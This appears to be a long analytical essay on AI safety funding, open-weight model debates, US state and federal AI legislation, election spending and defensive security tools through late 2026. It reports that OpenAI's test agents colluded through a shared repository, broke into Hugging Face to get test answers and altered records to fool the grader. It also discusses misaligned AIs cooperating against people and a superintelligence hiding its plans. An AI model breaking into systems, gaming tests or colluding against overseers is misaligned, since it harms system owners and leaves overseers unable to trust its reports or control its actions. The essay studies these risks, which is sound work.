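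More competitors help only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three companies each have a 30 percent chance of aligning their AI. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent. If they all use the same method, and it works for all of them or for none, that chance is 30 percent. Demski expects something closer to the second case, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems on similar data in similar ways.

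Finnveden thinks that if all the AI systems are misaligned, they may cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson replies that one of them could do better by betraying the others in return for a reward, which people could guarantee through the courts. But another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that people couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its side. Experiments can show whether current AI systems cooperate against their overseers, but not, with any certainty, what much smarter systems would do.

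This argument weakens the claim that the same defences would work whoever designed the attack. A filter may work equally well against all viruses, but people have to choose the filter, and in this scenario they take advice from the attacker. The argument doesn't weaken the case for using filters and secure software against human attackers, or against AI systems no smarter than the people watching them.

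### Years to install, months to double

Defences can fail even if nobody sabotages them, because people may not install them in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument to people who hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead. Commenting on Kokotajlo's repost, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AI systems, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Zvi reports that the United States has since banned federal funding for such research, but the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began and doesn't stop work that others fund.

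If a city takes three years to install air filters, the threats may be very different from the ones it planned for by the time the filters are running. Buterin's essay cites an estimate that the length of task an AI can complete on its own doubles about every seven months, which amounts to about 35-fold growth over three years. If the doubling time is four months, the growth is about 500-fold, though longer tasks don't translate directly into deadlier attacks.

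Slow installation is especially costly with a contagious disease. Suppose Buterin's three measures really do cut transmission 18-fold, but only in the places that have them. Then

average new infections per case = R × (1 − x + x/18)

where R is the average without any protection and x is the share of transmission that would have happened in protected places. If R is 3, the epidemic shrinks once x passes about 71 percent. If R is 15, x has to pass about 99 percent. At 50 percent, each case of the more contagious disease would still infect about eight people.

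Buterin agrees that much of this is unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, where large parts of government still run on paper. But he argues that in the world of *AI 2027*, if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a good answer to doubts about whether robots could install the equipment in time, but it is less convincing on whether they would be allowed to. A friendly AI that respects property would have to persuade thousands of landlords and school boards, while an AI building on empty land would not.

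This dispute is mainly about timelines. Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer AI takes, and Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room for defence. A donor could reasonably count on refitting a country's buildings before superintelligence arrives if they expect it in 20 years, but not if they expect it in three. Buterin himself wants to slow superintelligence down. He considers it less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30.

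### Giving both sides the same model

Defenders who need powerful AI can get it from open-weight models without depending on a company, but criminals can download the same models. This problem became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

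Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as modified copies that are hard to trace, but argued that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also warned that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders can't see when those models go wrong. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

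Buterin had made a similar argument a year earlier. He thinks that defence is hopeless mainly when one developer is so far ahead that nobody else can keep up, and that spreading the technology therefore makes everyone safer. Many people oppose open weights because they think defence is only possible if a well-meaning developer stays far ahead. Buterin's support for openness is more qualified than the letter's, because he doesn't think that releasing a model openly makes it good to advance AI's abilities. Kokotajlo agrees with him that hostility to open source is risky.

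Zvi disagrees with the letter almost completely. He considers the most advanced open-weight models unsafe, with no possible fix, because users can remove the safeguards. He says the letter's safety claims come from open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and find mistakes, and mostly don't apply to model weights. Many signatories also have a commercial motive, since a company that sells chips or cloud services earns more if the models that run on them are free.

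Zvi expects open models to match the hacking skills of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, within about a year. Defenders would then have to fix enough flaws in time or accept the damage, and do so again for each new generation of models. He argues that society can't protect itself by hardening its defences against the few threats it can name, because an unexpected one will eventually get through. Where researchers need to study a model's inner workings, he prefers to give them access without putting the weights online. That would preserve some of the safety benefits the letter describes, but it wouldn't help a hospital that wanted to run the model itself.

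The letter's claim about defenders is partly a matter of fact, and whether it holds probably depends on the field. A software company can often send a fix for a flaw to millions of machines within days, while a country facing a new virus has to test, make and distribute a vaccine. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He denies ever wanting to ban open weights, and points out that stopping American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

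Scott Alexander supports strong AI regulation, but he doesn't want to spend money or political capital on fighting open-weight models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he compares people who own their AI to free farmers and people who rent it from a company to serfs. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but thinks their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong. Most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral too, he says, so donations to them don't usually fund campaigns against open models.

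He has two reasons for waiting. First, open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, so if the closed ones are aligned, they can warn people and help them prepare. Second, he thinks governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one begins. If criminals use open models to steal billions of dollars, he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. Terrorists with biological weapons are usually incompetent, and the median death toll of the bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make these terrorists twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and he expects governments to panic at the first few deaths. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its plans until it could win.

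Alexander recognises that terrorists may attack too rarely to give a warning. If AI doubled their effectiveness every four months, they would go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly in three years. If attempts came at random, the chance of none in those three years would be about 5 percent at an average of one attempt a year, and about 55 percent at one every five years. Alexander thinks AI will also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments. But a ban after the first attack wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded, so the warning would have to come before anyone released the dangerous model.

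### How much power to concentrate

Better evidence could narrow many of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how much filters reduce infections, how quickly defenders fix flaws that AI finds, and how much a model helps someone with little training in biology. The pace of AI progress will also settle some of the argument about timelines. But people who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about who should have the power to stop a dangerous project.

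Zvi argues that withholding a dangerous model's weights leaves people freer than releasing them. Once such models are widely available, he thinks, people will either lose control to AI or accept surveillance like Bostrom's panopticon to stay safe. Buterin fears instead that governments and companies will centralise AI for safety, leaving nobody able to resist if the central system goes wrong. Both could be right, since each describes what might happen if the other's preferred policy failed.

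Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He wants countries to govern AI development together, and says this would be a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a commenter with a background in political science, replies that any of the council's five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto a resolution.

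The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids the council by starting with a deal between those two countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent. That delay would last only until ordinary hardware is enough to train a dangerous model.

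Buterin also favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which he sees as the least intrusive way to slow risky AI. He insists that it must cover armed forces, because he considers them the main source of danger and expects them to demand an exemption. An exemption would leave them with the most powerful AI.

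## What has money for AI policy achieved, and what opposition has it met?

No treaty limits AI hardware yet, but the EU and three American states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most advanced models. Groups funded by governance donors worked on some of these laws, though it is much harder to show that the grants caused the laws to pass. Since 2025 the AI industry and the Trump administration have worked hard to stop or override such laws. If Buterin is right about backlash, the donors may have provoked some of this opposition.

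### From a veto to three state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. The sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy had given several million dollars. Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

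Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and two of the same groups sponsored. It kept the safety plans, but the advocates gave up the audits and the shutdown requirement, which would have constrained companies most.

It isn't clear how much effect SB 53 has had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for the law and kept a separate scaling policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one plan for the law and another "for real" when it needs to. The two documents suggest that SB 53 hasn't become the rule Anthropic works by, though they don't prove that the compliance document has no substance.

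New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's July 2026 law includes the audits that California had dropped.

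The EU's duties for general-purpose models go back furthest, to FLI's warning of 2021, though FLI wasn't the only group to give it.

| Measure | What the public record shows | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Open Philanthropy funded a charity linked to one of them | That donors shaped its terms |
| SB 53 | Three advocacy groups sponsored it | That it would have failed without them |
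| RAISE Act | A political network with Anthropic's money backed its author for Congress after it had passed | That grants helped it pass |
| EU duties | FLI asked for them in 2021 | That FLI's request changed the text |
| Illinois audits | Coefficient offers grants for work on outside audits | That any such grant helped the law pass |

Encode, formerly Encode Justice, has the most traceable funding. Its disclosed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Much of FLI's money came from Buterin's SHIB gift, so he may have unintentionally helped fund Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

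States would have passed many AI laws without these donors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Funded groups sponsored very few of them. These groups probably had more influence on what the laws covered, because few legislators would have written a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models if nobody had suggested it.

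### The industry's money and Anthropic's

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, started in August 2025. It had already raised $100 million from the industry, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and even hired Fairshake's spokesman. On the day Moore's article appeared, Meta announced a separate super PAC for California and promised it tens of millions of dollars.

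Leading the Future had received $125 million by the eve of the November 2026 midterms, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). All of it came from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders.

Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed some months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its main organisation, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Because it is a 501(c)(4) group, outsiders can't tell how much of the other $40 million came from donors linked to effective altruism.

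*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. The condition does little to limit the group's campaign spending, because if Anthropic's $40 million pays for salaries and issue advertising, the group can spend its other $40 million on campaigns. By early November, according to Koltai, Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First $1 million of his own.

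| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent directly for or against federal candidates by 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million, including its allies |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from Bloomberg's count in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, made when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own spending total. The direct spending figures come from CNBC's count of federal filings, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The filings leave out some kinds of spending, which probably explains why CNBC's figures are lower. Both counts show that supporters of regulation spent slightly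 more than their opponents in this election, contrary to the common picture of a rich industry fighting poorly funded advocates.

Leading the Future's accounts are harder to follow. If it received $125 million and spent $54 million, it should have about $70 million left. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Some of the difference may have gone to state politics or running costs. Andreessen and Brockman also back a group that doesn't disclose its donors. In September, that group claimed to have $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres.

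### What the election money bought

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35. Public First spent more on this race than Good Ventures gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for two years of work.

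The industry didn't gain an ally either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It may have wanted to frighten other legislators more than to decide who won this race. Koltai analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Advertisements from the same network praised one candidate for opposing Donald Trump's movement and another for belonging to it. Such advertisements can't change anyone's mind about AI, but politicians can learn from them that writing an AI law draws well-funded opposition.

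But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with support from Public First. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Some winners have already disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI laws that its donors oppose.

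Several of those donors have had second thoughts. According to Bloomberg, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and Conway said he wouldn't give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future nevertheless plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and its opponents plan to as well. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June 2026 to fight industry money, spent over $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost.

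### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. A ten-year ban on state AI laws reached the Senate in a 2025 budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast reports. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

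The administration also opposed a Utah bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia, that resembled California's SB 53. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A house committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

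In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the midterms Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

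The industry has a reasonable complaint about conflicting laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association that counted the state bills, cites laws that require a website to check its users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. He says small firms suffer most from such conflicts (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker. It depends almost entirely on extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association's own economist assumed.

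Schruers's complaint also applies poorly to the laws that governance donors care about. The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no small firm does.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In mid-September 2026, senior members of the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and his under secretary for research called its ideology dangerous (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A White House memo said the movement put "shrimp over families", apparently a joke about its interest in animal welfare. David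 Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said its organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

In the conservative outlet Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the rules Amodei wants would depend on institutions that Anthropic, its investors or effective altruists control. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* focuses on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped investigate OpenAI's July breach, and alleges that Open Philanthropy partly funds it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

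The job and the marriage are facts, and Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also reports them. They are a fair reason to want evaluators with other sources of funding, but they don't show that Anthropic controls METR, let alone that METR's findings are wrong. The American Conservative also says Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Accenture isn't an effective altruist organisation, but it would have a financial incentive to keep Anthropic happy.

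Coefficient Giving funds most of the field, and the more groups it supports, the easier it is for critics to link them and present several opinions as one. An evaluator can then lose credibility with half the country because of a grant that had no effect on its work.

The attacks don't seem to have reduced public concern about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and says hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says people have become curious about the movement. But the administration may care less about the public than about Republican legislators, who now have a reason to avoid anyone with a grant from a foundation under attack.

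### Did the advocates provoke their opponents?

Buterin's prediction can't be tested on super PACs alone, because the industry's network, Leading the Future, came first and Public First was formed in response. If advocates provoked Leading the Future, they did so earlier, with bills such as SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz fought that bill in 2024 and helped launch Leading the Future less than a year after the veto.

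But the industry would probably have spent most of this money anyway. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund Fairshake to seek friendlier cryptocurrency laws, and the same method works for any industry. AI companies had hundreds of other state bills to worry about. They also had far more at stake than they spent, since $125 million is tiny compared with the value of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Advocacy more clearly affected whom its opponents targeted than how much they spent in total. Leading the Future wouldn't have spent $8 million against an obscure state legislator if he hadn't co-written the RAISE Act. Buterin is therefore partly right, because a successful bill can put its author in political danger. But this spending targeted one politician, and it didn't stop the law.

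The administration's attacks fit his prediction a little better, because they could draw on the funding network. But Trump already opposed regulation for reasons unrelated to grants. Forlini mentions competition with China and a stock market that depends on AI companies. If effective altruism didn't exist, the White House would have attacked the same opponents under a different label.

The best evidence that big political money backfires comes from the industry's side. Its attack on Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, according to Bloomberg, and contributed to the loss of Brockman's second gift. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Public First's money attracted less anger, perhaps because most voters already agreed with its cause. This evidence suggests that money spent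 on an unpopular cause provokes a backlash much more reliably than large sums alone do.

### The breach, the resignation and the voters

Grants also explain little about why AI policy moved so fast in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its ability to exploit software flaws. Its agents began passing messages through a software repository that their test environments shared. They worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, where they expected to find some of the test answers. To fool the automated grader, they then altered records of what they had done.

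Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach in his press release. The following week, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Days later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

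In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Electricity bills, noise and jobs, on which governance donors have spent little, probably mattered more in these votes than extinction. A separate CNBC survey, however, found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32 percent did not.

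These events would have changed the politics even without policy grants, but they wouldn't have produced a text for Congress to vote on. The Obernolte–Trahan draft was public by 4 June, so when the breach became news in July, the two representatives only had to revise and introduce it. The employees' letter had organisational support from two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards.

Chip controls followed the same pattern. Researchers at funded think tanks had spent years working out how to verify a chip's location before Congress treated the question as urgent. In November, a scandal about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping move restricted chips to China, gave Congress a reason to act. Lawmakers tried to attach several existing bills to the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, and leaders of both parties in the House supported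 adding chip restrictions, as Lau and colleagues report.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a ready proposal could help. Suppose a bill has a 2 percent chance of passing in a quiet year, whether or not a good text is ready. After a frightening incident, it has a 30 percent chance if the text exists and 10 percent if staff have to write one from scratch. The incident and the text therefore both contribute. If such an incident happens in one year out of four, preparing the text raises the bill's chance by 20 percentage points in a year with an incident, or 5 points averaged over all years.

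Funded policy work therefore looks useless for years and then suspiciously well timed. The Stanford Review describes a "premeditated effort" to exploit the breach, the letter and Coxon's resignation, and traces Guidelight's leaders and Encode's funders back to effective altruism. It also notes that Lieu and Obernolte have both received donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a company political committee. The article is good evidence that the groups know one another and were ready. It doesn't show that they wrote the bills or caused the accident they had prepared for.

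Ready-made bills don't always come from the donors' side. Obernolte and Trahan's included a freeze on state laws that many safety advocates disliked. Without advocates to object, Congress might have taken up that version in the rush after July.

### What Congress had before it in December 2026

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system causes an incident.

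The FRONTIER Act was the most developed of the broad bills. Trahan's new version would leave stronger state laws in place, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Other proposals went much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Lieu's bill would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

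Amodei joined the debate on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. The assessments would come before a company trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and the government could block training as well as release.

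The speed limit is the newest idea. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a company produced a new model every four months and would otherwise put each one to work on its successor immediately, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. A shorter cycle would slow by a larger proportion. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment.

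Amodei's position on preemption has moved a long way from Anthropic's own draft bill, which would have overridden large parts of the state laws. He now says a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Zvi strongly agrees with those points but doubts that the audits and risk reports would be effective, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed nothing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control the off-switch.

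Any of these bills needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House votes beyond the Democrats' own.

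## What has money for defensive technology produced?

Engineers can test a defensive tool by attacking it, so a donor can find out whether it works without waiting for a catastrophe. But even a tool that passes protects nobody until people install it. By both standards, the best results so far come from projects that governments and large companies funded, while private donors have mostly just announced funding amounts.

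### Announced sums and finished tools

Buterin plans to spend the ether he set aside in January 2026 over several years. In March, CryptoPotato put his recent funding for secure hardware and systems at about $40 million, which is probably the same ether valued at a different price. That figure is a budget, and it is unclear how much he has spent. CryptoPotato's report doesn't name a recipient, a finished device or a test. Buterin has pointed to Vensa, a project to make open chips commercially viable where security matters most. New chips usually take years to design and manufacture, so it would not be surprising if nothing had shipped yet.

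Some of his smaller gifts went to tools that already existed. In November 2025 he gave 128 ether each, together worth about $760,000, to Session and SimpleX, two encrypted messaging apps. People use both apps. Outside security firms had also reviewed both, but they did so before the gifts, so their reviews can't show what his money added.

Even less can be established about Entrepreneur First's defensive companies. A funding round shows that a company has persuaded investors, not that its product stops attacks, and there seems to be no public evaluation showing that any of these products do. A customer who had tested one against real intruders might prefer to keep the results private.

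The gap between promises and spending is widest at the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 it pledged a combined $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without a timetable. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes. If the outside estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is right, that year's safety grants would equal 1 percent of the pledge. These recent grants have had little time to produce anything, and no evaluation of them appears to exist.

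### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-measured case is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Each of the seven teams in the final had built a system that combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals and utilities depend on. The systems had to search about 54 million lines of code, and the teams couldn't step in once the final began. To earn full points for a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, then a patch that removed it without breaking the program's normal functions.

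According to DARPA's results, the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43 of them. (Early reports used a total of 70, which would make the rate 77 percent.) At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent. A hospital that ran only one of the systems should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review. The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them, which is a more convincing result.

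Running the systems cost an average of about $152 per task, such as searching a program or checking a recent change to it. This is not the cost of repairing one flaw, and it excludes the cost of building the systems. The contest's prizes alone came to $29.5 million. Once a system is paid for, though, running it costs very little compared with hiring a specialist.

The teams then published their systems for anyone to use, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered another $1.4 million to help get them into real infrastructure. But a 2026 paper on OSS-CRS, a framework for running the systems on ordinary machines, reported that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. One finalist, Trail of Bits, had however released a version for laptops. After the developers of OSS-CRS adapted the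 winning system, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

The tools work on real code, but it is much less clear whether many maintainers use them. Adapting them was cheap and unglamorous compared with the prizes, and a donor could have paid for it as soon as the contest ended.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A tool that finds software flaws improves security only if someone repairs them. If an AI system finds 100 real flaws a month in a program and its maintainers can fix 40, the list of known, unrepaired flaws grows by 720 in a year. Anyone who steals the list gets 720 ways into the program without having to search for them.

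Anthropic's figures from April 2026 suggest a similar backlog. The company reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. Anthropic was still checking and reporting many of the flaws at the time, so the share should have risen since. It also offered defenders up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Defenders can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteers to check the patches.

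Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. In April, Mozilla reported that another release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Unlike many open-source projects, Mozilla employs security engineers and can update most users automatically.

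The curl project, which maintains a program that transfers data in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after people had flooded it with false reports written by AI. In mid-2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, calculated that only about 5 percent of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. But he doesn't object to AI as such, and in the autumn of 2025 a researcher who used AI tools carefully sent him a list that led to about 50 fixes.

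These cases suggest that keeping up with repairs depends mostly on staff, though they don't settle whether repair is falling behind everywhere. Well-paid engineers at Mozilla could handle hundreds of findings, while a small project struggled with worthless ones. A donor may therefore achieve more by paying a maintainer's salary than by funding another tool for finding flaws.

Even fixing a flaw quickly can create a new danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw, and use it against people who haven't updated. AI makes that comparison faster too.

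### Cryptography in December 2026

In late 2026 AI research provided an unplanned test of one defence, "post-quantum" cryptography, which has to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Before a browser and a website exchange private data, they agree on a secret key, and the website proves its identity with a digital signature in its certificate. Most systems have long done both with RSA or elliptic-curve methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

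ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain questions about which points lie close together seem very hard to answer. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra pattern keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). That key length is obsolete, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

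On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which Anthropic calls "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security*, 2026). That means it is faster only when keys are large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one needs 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2^(n/2). The new method is faster only if n is above 1,000. At n = 400 it needs 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, while the old one needs 2⁴⁰⁰.

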